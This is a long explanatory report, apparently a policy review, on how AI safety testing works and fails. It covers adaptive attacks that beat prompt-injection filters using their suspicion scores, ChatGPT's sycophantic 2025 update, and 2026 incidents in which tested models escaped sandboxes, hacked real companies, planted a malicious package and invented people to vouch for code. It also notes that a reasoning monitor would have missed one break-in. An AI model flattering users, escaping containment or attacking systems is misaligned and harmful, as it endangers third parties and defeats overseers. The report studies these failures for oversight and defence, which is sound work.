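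Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 people, who beat every defence they faced. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a selected subset of scenarios, the contestants collectively succeeded 100% of the time and the automated search 69%. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical contestant would do better than the software.

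### Why a low score on a fixed test sets no limit

The tests that gave 1% and over 95% can both be right, as a small example shows.

Suppose a filter is meant to stop a chatbot from writing the fake bank email. An attacker chooses whom to claim to be, what reason to give and what format to ask for. With ten options for each, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible requests, and exactly one gets past the filter.

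Suppose that only one of 1,000 requests gets past a filter, and a researcher tests a random 100 of them. There is a 90% chance that the sample excludes the request that works, in which case the researcher reports an attack success rate of 0%. Otherwise, the researcher reports 1%, and either result makes the filter look excellent.

An attacker who can see the suspicion score the filter gives each request can work out the three choices one at a time, because the score drops a little whenever one of them is right. The attacker keeps the reason and format the same and tries the ten identities until the score drops, then does the same with the reasons and finally the formats. After at most 30 tries, the attacker has a request that works every time.

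The researcher and the attacker tested the same filter, but the researcher's 100 requests were fixed in advance, while the attacker used each failure to choose the next try. The researcher would also have reported 0% for a perfect filter, so the fixed test cannot distinguish a perfect filter from one that fails within 30 tries.

Real tests are usually less informative than the one in the example, where the researcher drew a random sample of everything an attacker might try. Published attack sets consist of old attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers have often trained their defences on similar examples. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

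A high attack success rate on a fixed test is much more informative than a low one. When Gray Swan's 4,700 old attacks made nearly every model break its policies, that showed those models could fail. But a fixed test can establish only a minimum for how weak a system is. The low rates in Gray Swan's tracker are also only minimums, to the extent that they rest on attacks from earlier contests.

Adaptive tests don't prove that a defence is secure either. Nasr and colleagues say that the most an experiment can do is try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail. The strength of this evidence for security depends on who tried, for how long and with what help. Thousands of hours of unsuccessful attacks on Anthropic's jailbreak filters are therefore stronger evidence than a low attack success rate on a list of old prompts.

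### How real attacks differ

Real attackers often have a harder job than contestants or researchers. The attacker in the example needed only 30 tries because the filter's score was visible and nobody intervened. If the service banned every account at its tenth refusal, the same attack would take up to three accounts. With the same ban and no visible score, the attacker would have to guess, which would take about 500 tries on average and about 50 accounts. A defence may therefore deter most people even if an attacker can eventually beat it.

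Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence would hold, not how much work it would take to break. They therefore assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, and they gave their automated search the filters' confidence scores. They do not count a defence as truly secure if a cluster of computers can beat it in a day, though they accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Contests also make repeated attempts easy. An Arena contestant could fail dozens of times for each success, and the DEF CON organisers needed special access so that developers wouldn't ban people for repeatedly asking for forbidden things.

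Account bans only help if the attacker has to practise on the real service. Attackers can instead develop an attack on a model with public weights, where they can't be banned, and then try it on the target. The Arena results suggest this can work, since attacks often carried over between models. However, they carried over best from robust models to weaker ones, so an attack developed on a weak model is less likely to work on a robust one.

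Banning accounts also does little to stop indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account with the developer, only a place to put the text. If 100,000 agents read one web page and only 0.3% of them follow its hidden instructions, the attacker still controls 300. The contests impose almost no penalty for failed attempts, which is fairly realistic for this kind of attack.

The scenarios were less realistic in other ways. Contestants knew what they had to achieve, and a judge quickly told them whether they had done it. Outside a contest, an attacker has to get the text in front of the right agent while it is doing a suitable task, often without knowing which model it runs on or what tools it has. A company might also require a person to approve payments, or notice that an agent has started sending files to a stranger. In the test of StruQ, an attack counted as a success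 if it made the model print a particular phrase, which shows that an attacker can control the answer but is harmless in itself.

A policy violation may do no harm in real use, just as a jailbroken chatbot's answer may be of little use to an attacker. An agent's violation can cause harm more directly, for example when it sends a patient's records to a stranger. But the Arena contest also covered scam messages and copyrighted text, and it counted each of these as one success, the same as a leaked medical file. Its totals are therefore a much better guide to how easily agents break their rules than to how much damage they would do.

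## Harms missing from the test list: flattery, other languages and social effects

The contests and bounties covered only the harms their organisers had chosen, and a developer's own tests can be just as limited. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Flattery can do harm without any attacker, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

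OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the chatbot praised them whatever they said. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* describes a Reddit post by someone who had told ChatGPT about stopping their medication. According to the post, ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on that case.

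This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that, besides flattering users, the model fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

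OpenAI published two explanations. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback from users. The longer one followed on 2 May and explained how the feedback had changed the model. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The score combines several signals, such as correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably weakened the one that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had tested this change and several others separately, and each had looked like an improvement.

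Before launching the combined update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and chat. The results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update. Expert testers, who are staff with a good sense of how the model should behave, spent time talking to it. Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and user data than to the testers' concerns, and launched the update.

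The offline tests may have measured maths and coding well. The A/B test had a more basic problem, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used such ratings to help judge it. If the model had learned to flatter people for approval, the flattery would improve its results on that test.

Averages can also hide rare harms. Suppose flattery pleases 999 users in 1,000 and encourages the other one to do something dangerous. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about ten people in danger, but the average rating would still go up. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate would put 500,000 people at risk.

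OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy but had not included it in its pre-release checks. Staff had discussed it, and the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the expert testers, but that is easier to say in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, points out that models often seem odd during development and that it is hard to tell what is wrong with them. It estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check, and only the hands-on testers sensed a problem.

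The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and its account suggests that commercial motives played a part. According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but OpenAI overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. If this account is right, OpenAI had a commercial reason not to look harder, in addition to the gap in its tests.

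OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even small changes along with their known limitations. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. A sycophancy test covers only the harm that users had just found. Acting on testers' impressions could do more, because it might stop the launch of a model with a flaw that nobody has yet named.

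### What developers' reports leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines how much developers and outsiders report on seven harms other than flattery, from stereotypes to carbon emissions. It covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model. It also covers 248 sources from after release, nearly all with results from third parties.

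They scored each report from 0 to 3 on every topic. On bias, for instance, a report got 0 for not mentioning it, 1 for a vague statement that the developer checks for it, 2 for a result on a named test, and 3 for a result with enough detail about the method for readers to understand it properly. For environmental and financial costs, a report could also get 1 for technical details, such as the type of chip, from which a reader might estimate the cost.

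Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The real gap is smaller because a developer's report scored 0 on every topic it left out, whereas a third-party study was scored only on the topics it covered. By a rough calculation from the study's tables, developers' release reports average about 1.7 on the topics they mention, which is still well below the third parties' average.

The omissions are more relevant to the question of what is on the list. In the table, a study that tests ten models on one topic counts as ten results.

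| Topic | Developers' release reports that leave it out | Results from third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and other sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

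Outsiders did most of the work on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, which anyone can study by sending prompts to a model. They produced nothing on working conditions, because only the developer and its contractors know how many people labelled the data, in which countries and on what terms. Developers also control information about where their training data came from, how much computing power they used and what it cost. Estimating emissions also requires the data centre's location, and one interviewee said some computing providers won't disclose even the zip code.

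Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on models or evaluations, mostly at companies and non-profits. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or meet a legal requirement. The same person called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Several interviewees said sensitive content gets more attention, partly because an offensive answer can embarrass the company. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common these motives are, but the accounts fit the pattern in the reports.

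Topics can also drop off the list. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023.

The study measured how much detail people published about their tests, not how good the tests were. Reuel and colleagues also left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, because those cover subjects such as biological weapons. Developers' low scores therefore don't mean that they test little overall. Developers may be concentrating on different harms.

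### Whether automated attackers can replace people

Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that comparisons of automated attackers with human red-teamers measure only how well an attacker searches a list that someone else wrote. Some researchers have concluded from these comparisons that developers will soon need few human red-teamers, since automated attackers have become much cheaper than people.

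*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) makes one of those comparisons. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a website where players solve puzzles by attacking AI models. Players solved a puzzle 69.5% of the time when they used a program for at least some of their attempts, and 47.6% of the time when they worked entirely by hand.

Automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts and manual ones 8, so part of the programs' advantage comes from persistence, which is easy to automate. In one session, the program needed 614 attempts to get a hidden entry out of a database. When people succeeded by hand, they were usually faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6. But players rarely write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes, so the two times aren't directly comparable. Players who can write such programs may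 also be better attackers to begin with.

Mulla and colleagues, who work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible, don't recommend dropping human testers. They suggest that people come up with promising attacks and programs then try the variations. Gaikwad is therefore arguing against a stronger conclusion than theirs. His point about the puzzles still holds, because the designers set each one's goal, such as making the model reveal a secret string. A player who noticed the model flattering users or giving bad medical advice would have scored nothing.

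Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test's designers had in mind and the people who use the system. He argues that designers' lists of harms reflect their own surroundings, which for the standard tests means the English language, American and British law, and Western institutions. An automated attacker can search such a list more thoroughly than any person, but it won't reveal that a harm is missing from the list. To find a missing harm, he thinks, developers usually need testers who know a place where it occurs.

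He supports this with cases from other fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that nearly all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedures rather than broken mathematics. Similarly, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. According to a 2020 study that Gaikwad cites, the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More measurements on light-skinned volunteers would not have uncovered the error.

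These cases show that experts can overlook a whole class of failures for years, but not that the remedy must always come from outsiders. Some of OpenAI's own testers had sensed ChatGPT's flattery, which makes it a partial counterexample.

### The same requests in six languages

Gaikwad also ran a small experiment. He took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, and used a program to translate them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He sent the originals and the translations to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and used a small classifier to label each answer safe or unsafe. The experiment took about two hours on a laptop.

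He excluded the 25 requests about copyright, because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so a safe-looking answer might only reflect poor Yoruba. That left 75 requests in each language, 50 of them plain and 25 with some background text.

| Language | Unsafe answers to 50 plain requests | Unsafe answers to 25 requests with background | Total out of 75 |
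|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The model gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in the five other languages, or 9.3%, and none in English. Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 800 times. That calculation probably overstates the certainty, because it treats the 375 requests as independent when they are the same 75 requests in five translations.

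A simpler check compares one language at a time with English. Five requests got an unsafe answer in Tagalog and a safe one in English, and none got the reverse. If language made no difference, each of the five would have been equally likely to get its unsafe answer in either language, and the chance of all five getting it in Tagalog would be (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. For Swahili and Bengali, with eight such requests each, the chance is 1 in 256. The difference is probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

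The labels are the weakest part of the experiment. No speaker of Yoruba checked the six answers behind the highest Yoruba figure, and a small classifier may make more mistakes in Yoruba than in English. Gaikwad thinks his rates are too low, if anything, because native speakers would write more natural requests than a translation program. He may be right, but false alarms by the classifier would push the rates up, and he did not measure them. He tested a single, small model, so the result is weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026.

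The experiment also supports only part of his argument. He used software to translate an existing list, run the attacks and grade the results, and he added no new harm to the list. Once a person had thought of trying Swahili, automation found the failures in an afternoon. MM-ART, an automated method he cites, likewise found up to 195% more failures in long conversations in other languages than in single English messages, though some of that difference may come from the length of the conversations.

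Together, these results suggest that English-only tests make models look safer than they are. They don't rule out using a machine to extend the list of harms. A developer could ask a capable model to propose harms that might matter in, say, rural Nigeria, and then have local specialists judge the proposals. Gaikwad accepts that his claim would fail if an automated attacker starting from an English-centred list found local harms as often as local testers do. His experiment didn't include that comparison.

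### Adding harms after release

The strongest objection to Gaikwad is that developers don't need a complete list before release. Users run into the missing harms, developers hear about them, and the next round of tests includes them. OpenAI did roughly this in 2025, when it withdrew the flattering update within days and promised to test for sycophancy from then on.

Gaikwad accepts that this process works to some extent. In 2023, other researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time with requests in less common languages, compared with 9.3% in his study. He thinks developers may have learned from such reports since then. But the two studies used different models and methods, so the lower rate is only weak evidence of progress.

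He replies that developers can add only the harms they hear about. Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so a harm to Yoruba speakers in a small town may never appear in them. Faster updates wouldn't help those people, because developers would still have no report of the harm.

ChatGPT's flattery was nearly as easy to detect after release as a harm can be, because the model's behaviour changed for a huge number of people at once and they complained loudly in public. Even so, The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, dates one of the first signs to March, weeks before the update. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders were getting puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

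OpenAI was monitoring conversations at the time, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. They were not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and OpenAI didn't see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. For some users, the effects lasted weeks or months. Withdrawing one update could not have dealt with all of this, since some of it had started before the update.

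Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers test their systems for a typical adult, although many users are children, teenagers or elderly people. They describe a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug. In-house red teams consist mostly of adult technical staff, who would recognise the danger at once and might not think to test for it. Williams and Scurrell base their argument on reported incidents and didn't test whether teams with specialists in child development or ageing find more. Harms that build up slowly are especially easy to overlook. Dependence on a chatbot, for example, may take months to develop, so a test that grades single answers won't detect it.

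Late discovery is also a problem because people use the model in the meantime. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' later reports tend to be more thorough than the ones they publish at release, but OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 came out a year and a half after the model, when many customers had already chosen it.

The objection is therefore strong for harms that many people notice quickly and report in a language the developer reads, but much weaker when people don't know that the chatbot is harming them or have no easy way to report it. To find those harms, developers would have to use testers who know these people's circumstances or monitor for a wider range of problems.

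### Microsoft's attempt to widen the list

Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* acknowledges that many of the most serious failures require expertise in a subject, language or region that no in-house team can fully supply. Microsoft started the External Red Team Alliance in July 2026 to bring in some of that expertise.

Through the alliance, Microsoft has funded research on AI safety and security at 18 university laboratories on six continents. It is also building a network of specialists who can join its red team's tests when a job calls for knowledge of a particular language, culture or technical field. The network is closer to what Gaikwad wants, since the specialists could tell Microsoft that a harm is missing from its tests while testing is still under way.

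The gifts come without conditions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* reports that Microsoft doesn't want to steer the research. The laboratories are therefore free to study harms that Microsoft never thought of or would prefer not to hear about, but they can also choose unrelated subjects. NYU (2026) says its Alignment Research Group received $25,000 for existing work on the longer-term dangers of highly capable AI, which is a different subject from local harms in neglected languages.

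The sums appear modest. If every laboratory received as much as NYU's, the total would be $450,000, compared with $300,000 in prizes for a single Gray Swan contest that autumn. Gaikwad wants developers to fund non-Western testing every year, and the makers of safety tests to state which languages, legal systems and settings their tests cover. Microsoft's launch announcement contains no findings from the alliance, so the alliance's effect on the company's own test list is still unknown.

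## What testers find with access to weights, training data and internal records

Even a specialist who knows exactly which harm to look for can learn only from a model's answers. Developers can examine much more, including transcripts of earlier tests, training records and the model's weights. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that models from four companies had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In several cases, the evidence had been in logs for weeks or months before anyone looked.

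### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The tests were mostly capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Developers use them to estimate how much a model could help a hacker. The exercises normally run in a sandbox, a set of computers sealed off from everything else.

The first case became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported an intrusion. The intruders were OpenAI's models, which had escaped their sandbox during an in-house test and were looking for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own security alert came on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

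In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response didn't know about the messages or their significance. They repaired the affected system, and testing resumed.

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems from an exercise built by Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for several developers. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies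 had left a connection open. Neither company had noticed the intrusions, and nor had the two victims Anthropic managed to reach.

That search missed a fourth incident, which dated from January. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic says staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR to examine. Anthropic then ran automatic checks on about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million they flagged, but found no other case as serious.

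Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught misbehaviour by models in its own tests three days after it began. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to its *Incident Report*, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A project maintainer spotted the code and rejected it.

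According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July about a break-in during one of its exercises. Irregular notified Meta and Google around the same time. Anthropic had told Irregular about the Claude incidents only two days earlier, so Anthropic's search probably led to the discovery of the others.

| Who ran the test | Whose models | Who noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
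| OpenAI | OpenAI's | Hugging Face, the victim, then OpenAI's security monitoring | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Irregular | Anthropic's | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | 30 July, with a fourth case in September |
| AISI | Anthropic's and OpenAI's | AISI's security monitoring | 4 August |
| Irregular | OpenAI's | Irregular, which told OpenAI | 4 August |
| Irregular | Meta's | Irregular, which told Meta | 6 August |
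| Irregular | Google's | Irregular, which told Google | 18 September |

Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after journalists had reported them. Fortune (2026) credits the news site The Information with the Meta story. In a statement carried by The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said its model had exploited a security flaw in an outside service. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May by basic means such as guessing passwords. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had known about the break-ins since the end of July but felt that they did not require public disclosure.

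Irregular says its cases all had the same cause. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, therefore treats them mainly as one supplier's mistake rather than as four developers losing control of their models. This explains how the models got online, but not why some kept attacking after finding signs that their targets were real.

### How the transcripts changed the explanation

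In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been working from false instructions, and in its written reasoning it repeatedly called the internet a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it before the library removed it about an hour later. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's database.

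Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs the model had seen during the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently in the middle of a task.

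The researchers also restarted the model partway through the incident and changed what it had just seen. Just before it committed to its plan, they added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which its reasoning acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Telling it explicitly that it had reached the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route. A reminder of the limits of the exercise worked 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

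The model that had behaved best, an unreleased research model, had broken into a company, concluded that the company was real, and stopped. In July, Anthropic gave this as one reason for cautious optimism, but in most of the reruns the model carried on with the attack. Sabin reports that Google's Gemini also stopped once it realised that it had reached real companies. Without reruns, three such cases are weak evidence that Gemini would usually stop.

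Someone with only a chat window could not have run these experiments. The experiments did not require the weights, but they did require the full transcript, including the model's reasoning, and the ability to restart the model from a chosen point without its usual filters.

Anthropic also used white-box tools, including one that describes the model's internal activity in ordinary language. These gave weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. The descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more. The mistake in July, however, came from taking the written reasoning at face value.

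### What the training records showed

OpenAI and Anthropic also looked for causes in their training records. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind its research model had increasingly rewarded elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the test system. Its test records pointed to another cause, which was that agents stuck on tasks that might be impossible had kept trying riskier methods. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

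Anthropic found no single cause in its own records, so it tried to produce similar behaviour deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model on 80 exercises known to reward cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This shows that flawed exercises can produce such behaviour, but not that they caused the incidents. An outsider could have found the difference between the model before and after training by prompting both versions, but would have needed the training records to explain it.

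### Why full access was not enough

Anthropic had the weights, training data and logs before it released Mythos 5, but its audits did not reveal misbehaviour this serious. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real, and that could not be solved within the permitted limits. When researchers built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The flaw was easy to reproduce once researchers knew which test to build, so the main problem was Anthropic's choice of tests.

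Nobody had been reading most of the logs either. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were over. A proper search began only after a competitor's announcement, and preparations for an outside investigation later revealed the incident that the search had missed.

More automated reading would help, but it can also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested several new monitors on the incidents, those that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to the same wrong conclusion, that the internet was simulated.

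### Why testers use models without safeguards

In all of these tests, the models ran with some or all of their usual safeguards switched off. Safeguards make it hard to interpret a test of what a model can do.

Suppose a model could complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses 95% of them. A tester who uses the public version sees it attempt five tasks and complete about three. A weaker model that never refuses but can complete only three tasks would get the same score. If someone publishes a jailbreak that stops the refusals, the first model will complete 60 tasks, while the second will still complete three. The developer needs to know which model it has before deciding how strong the safeguards must be.

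Charnock and colleagues add that usage limits on a public product can prevent testers from running enough attempts to get a statistically meaningful result. But testers don't always need to remove every safeguard. In the three incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic had turned off the classifiers and monitoring but left the models' safety training in place.

Results from these tests are also weak evidence of how often the public product would misbehave. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

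### 153 novices in a laboratory

A model without safeguards may give a detailed answer that nobody can use. A jailbreak test cannot detect this because it grades only the text of the answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped novices do biology tasks.

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. One of the senior researchers came from METR. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the tested models. Funders had input into the design but no authority over it. The researchers did not need weights or training data. They used a fully equipped laboratory and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off.

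The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction through tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

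Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3% of the internet group), but a difference that large could plausibly be due to chance.

Transcripts of the AI conversations help explain the results. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials when they had to choose pieces of DNA to assemble. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

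In Anthropic's earlier trial with 24 people, a model without safeguards significantly improved participants' written plans for obtaining a virus. The two trials used different models and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that better plans don't necessarily lead to success in the laboratory.

The trial does not show that the models were useless to novices. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

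Hong and colleagues warn against treating these results as a worst case. Newer models are much more capable, and people have had more practice at using them. Repeating the trial for every new model would be difficult, because participants spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory. Tests of written answers are much quicker, so they will remain the main evidence about most models at release.

### Whether outsiders should see more

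Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access would help outside testers find dangerous abilities they now miss and avoid false alarms. Testers could also check a developer's reported results, including whether it had published only the favourable ones. The incidents partly support this argument by showing that transcripts and training records contain important evidence. But developers' staff did most of the published analysis, so the incidents are weaker evidence of how well outsiders would use the same material.

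The risks depend on what outside testers receive. The most immediate danger comes from letting a model without safeguards act on real computers. Tests by Irregular and AISI led to attacks on third parties without requiring access to a model's internals. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them after asking testers to check that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that each task has a solution, give the model clear limits, and monitor it live. OpenAI's models escaped from an in-house test, so keeping such tests in-house would not remove the danger.

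Access to the weights and classifiers creates a different risk, because a tester who knows where a classifier fails could misuse that knowledge or leak it to attackers. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal its size and parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by letting testers run their analyses through a controlled interface, without receiving a copy of the weights. Developers could also give testers temporary accounts and log everything they open.

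The main concern with internal records is confidentiality. An auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Transcripts can also identify victims, so Anthropic initially planned to publish only one. Setting up safe access takes time from staff who understand the systems, and a developer may have few to spare. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the testers and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. They also propose matching access to risk, so that testers would get prompts and basic information for a minor update and full access for a model far more capable than its predecessors.

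Some outside investigators already get such records. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation of the OpenAI incident in August. METR's agreement with Anthropic on the Claude incidents runs for an initial eight weeks. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with METR.

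The case for sharing is strongest for test transcripts and the ability to rerun them. Transcripts and reruns produced much of the most useful evidence about the Claude incidents, and they reveal less about how a developer builds its models than training data or weights would. Reruns can also be fairly safe. In Anthropic's longer reruns, a second model simulated the computer's responses, so Mythos 5 could continue its attack without being connected to any real system.

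## METR's reviews of Anthropic: what an auditor with inside access disputed

METR, which investigated the OpenAI break-in, also checks Anthropic's public claims about the dangers of its models. In reviews published in May, October and November 2026, METR agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, but disputed much of Anthropic's evidence and reasoning.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that split off from the Alignment Research Center at the end of 2023. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments.

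### The argument in a risk report

In a risk report, a company assesses how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, including models that only its own staff can use. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable of these, called Model 2 in the report, was for internal use only and was slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. The dangers covered are misaligned models, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

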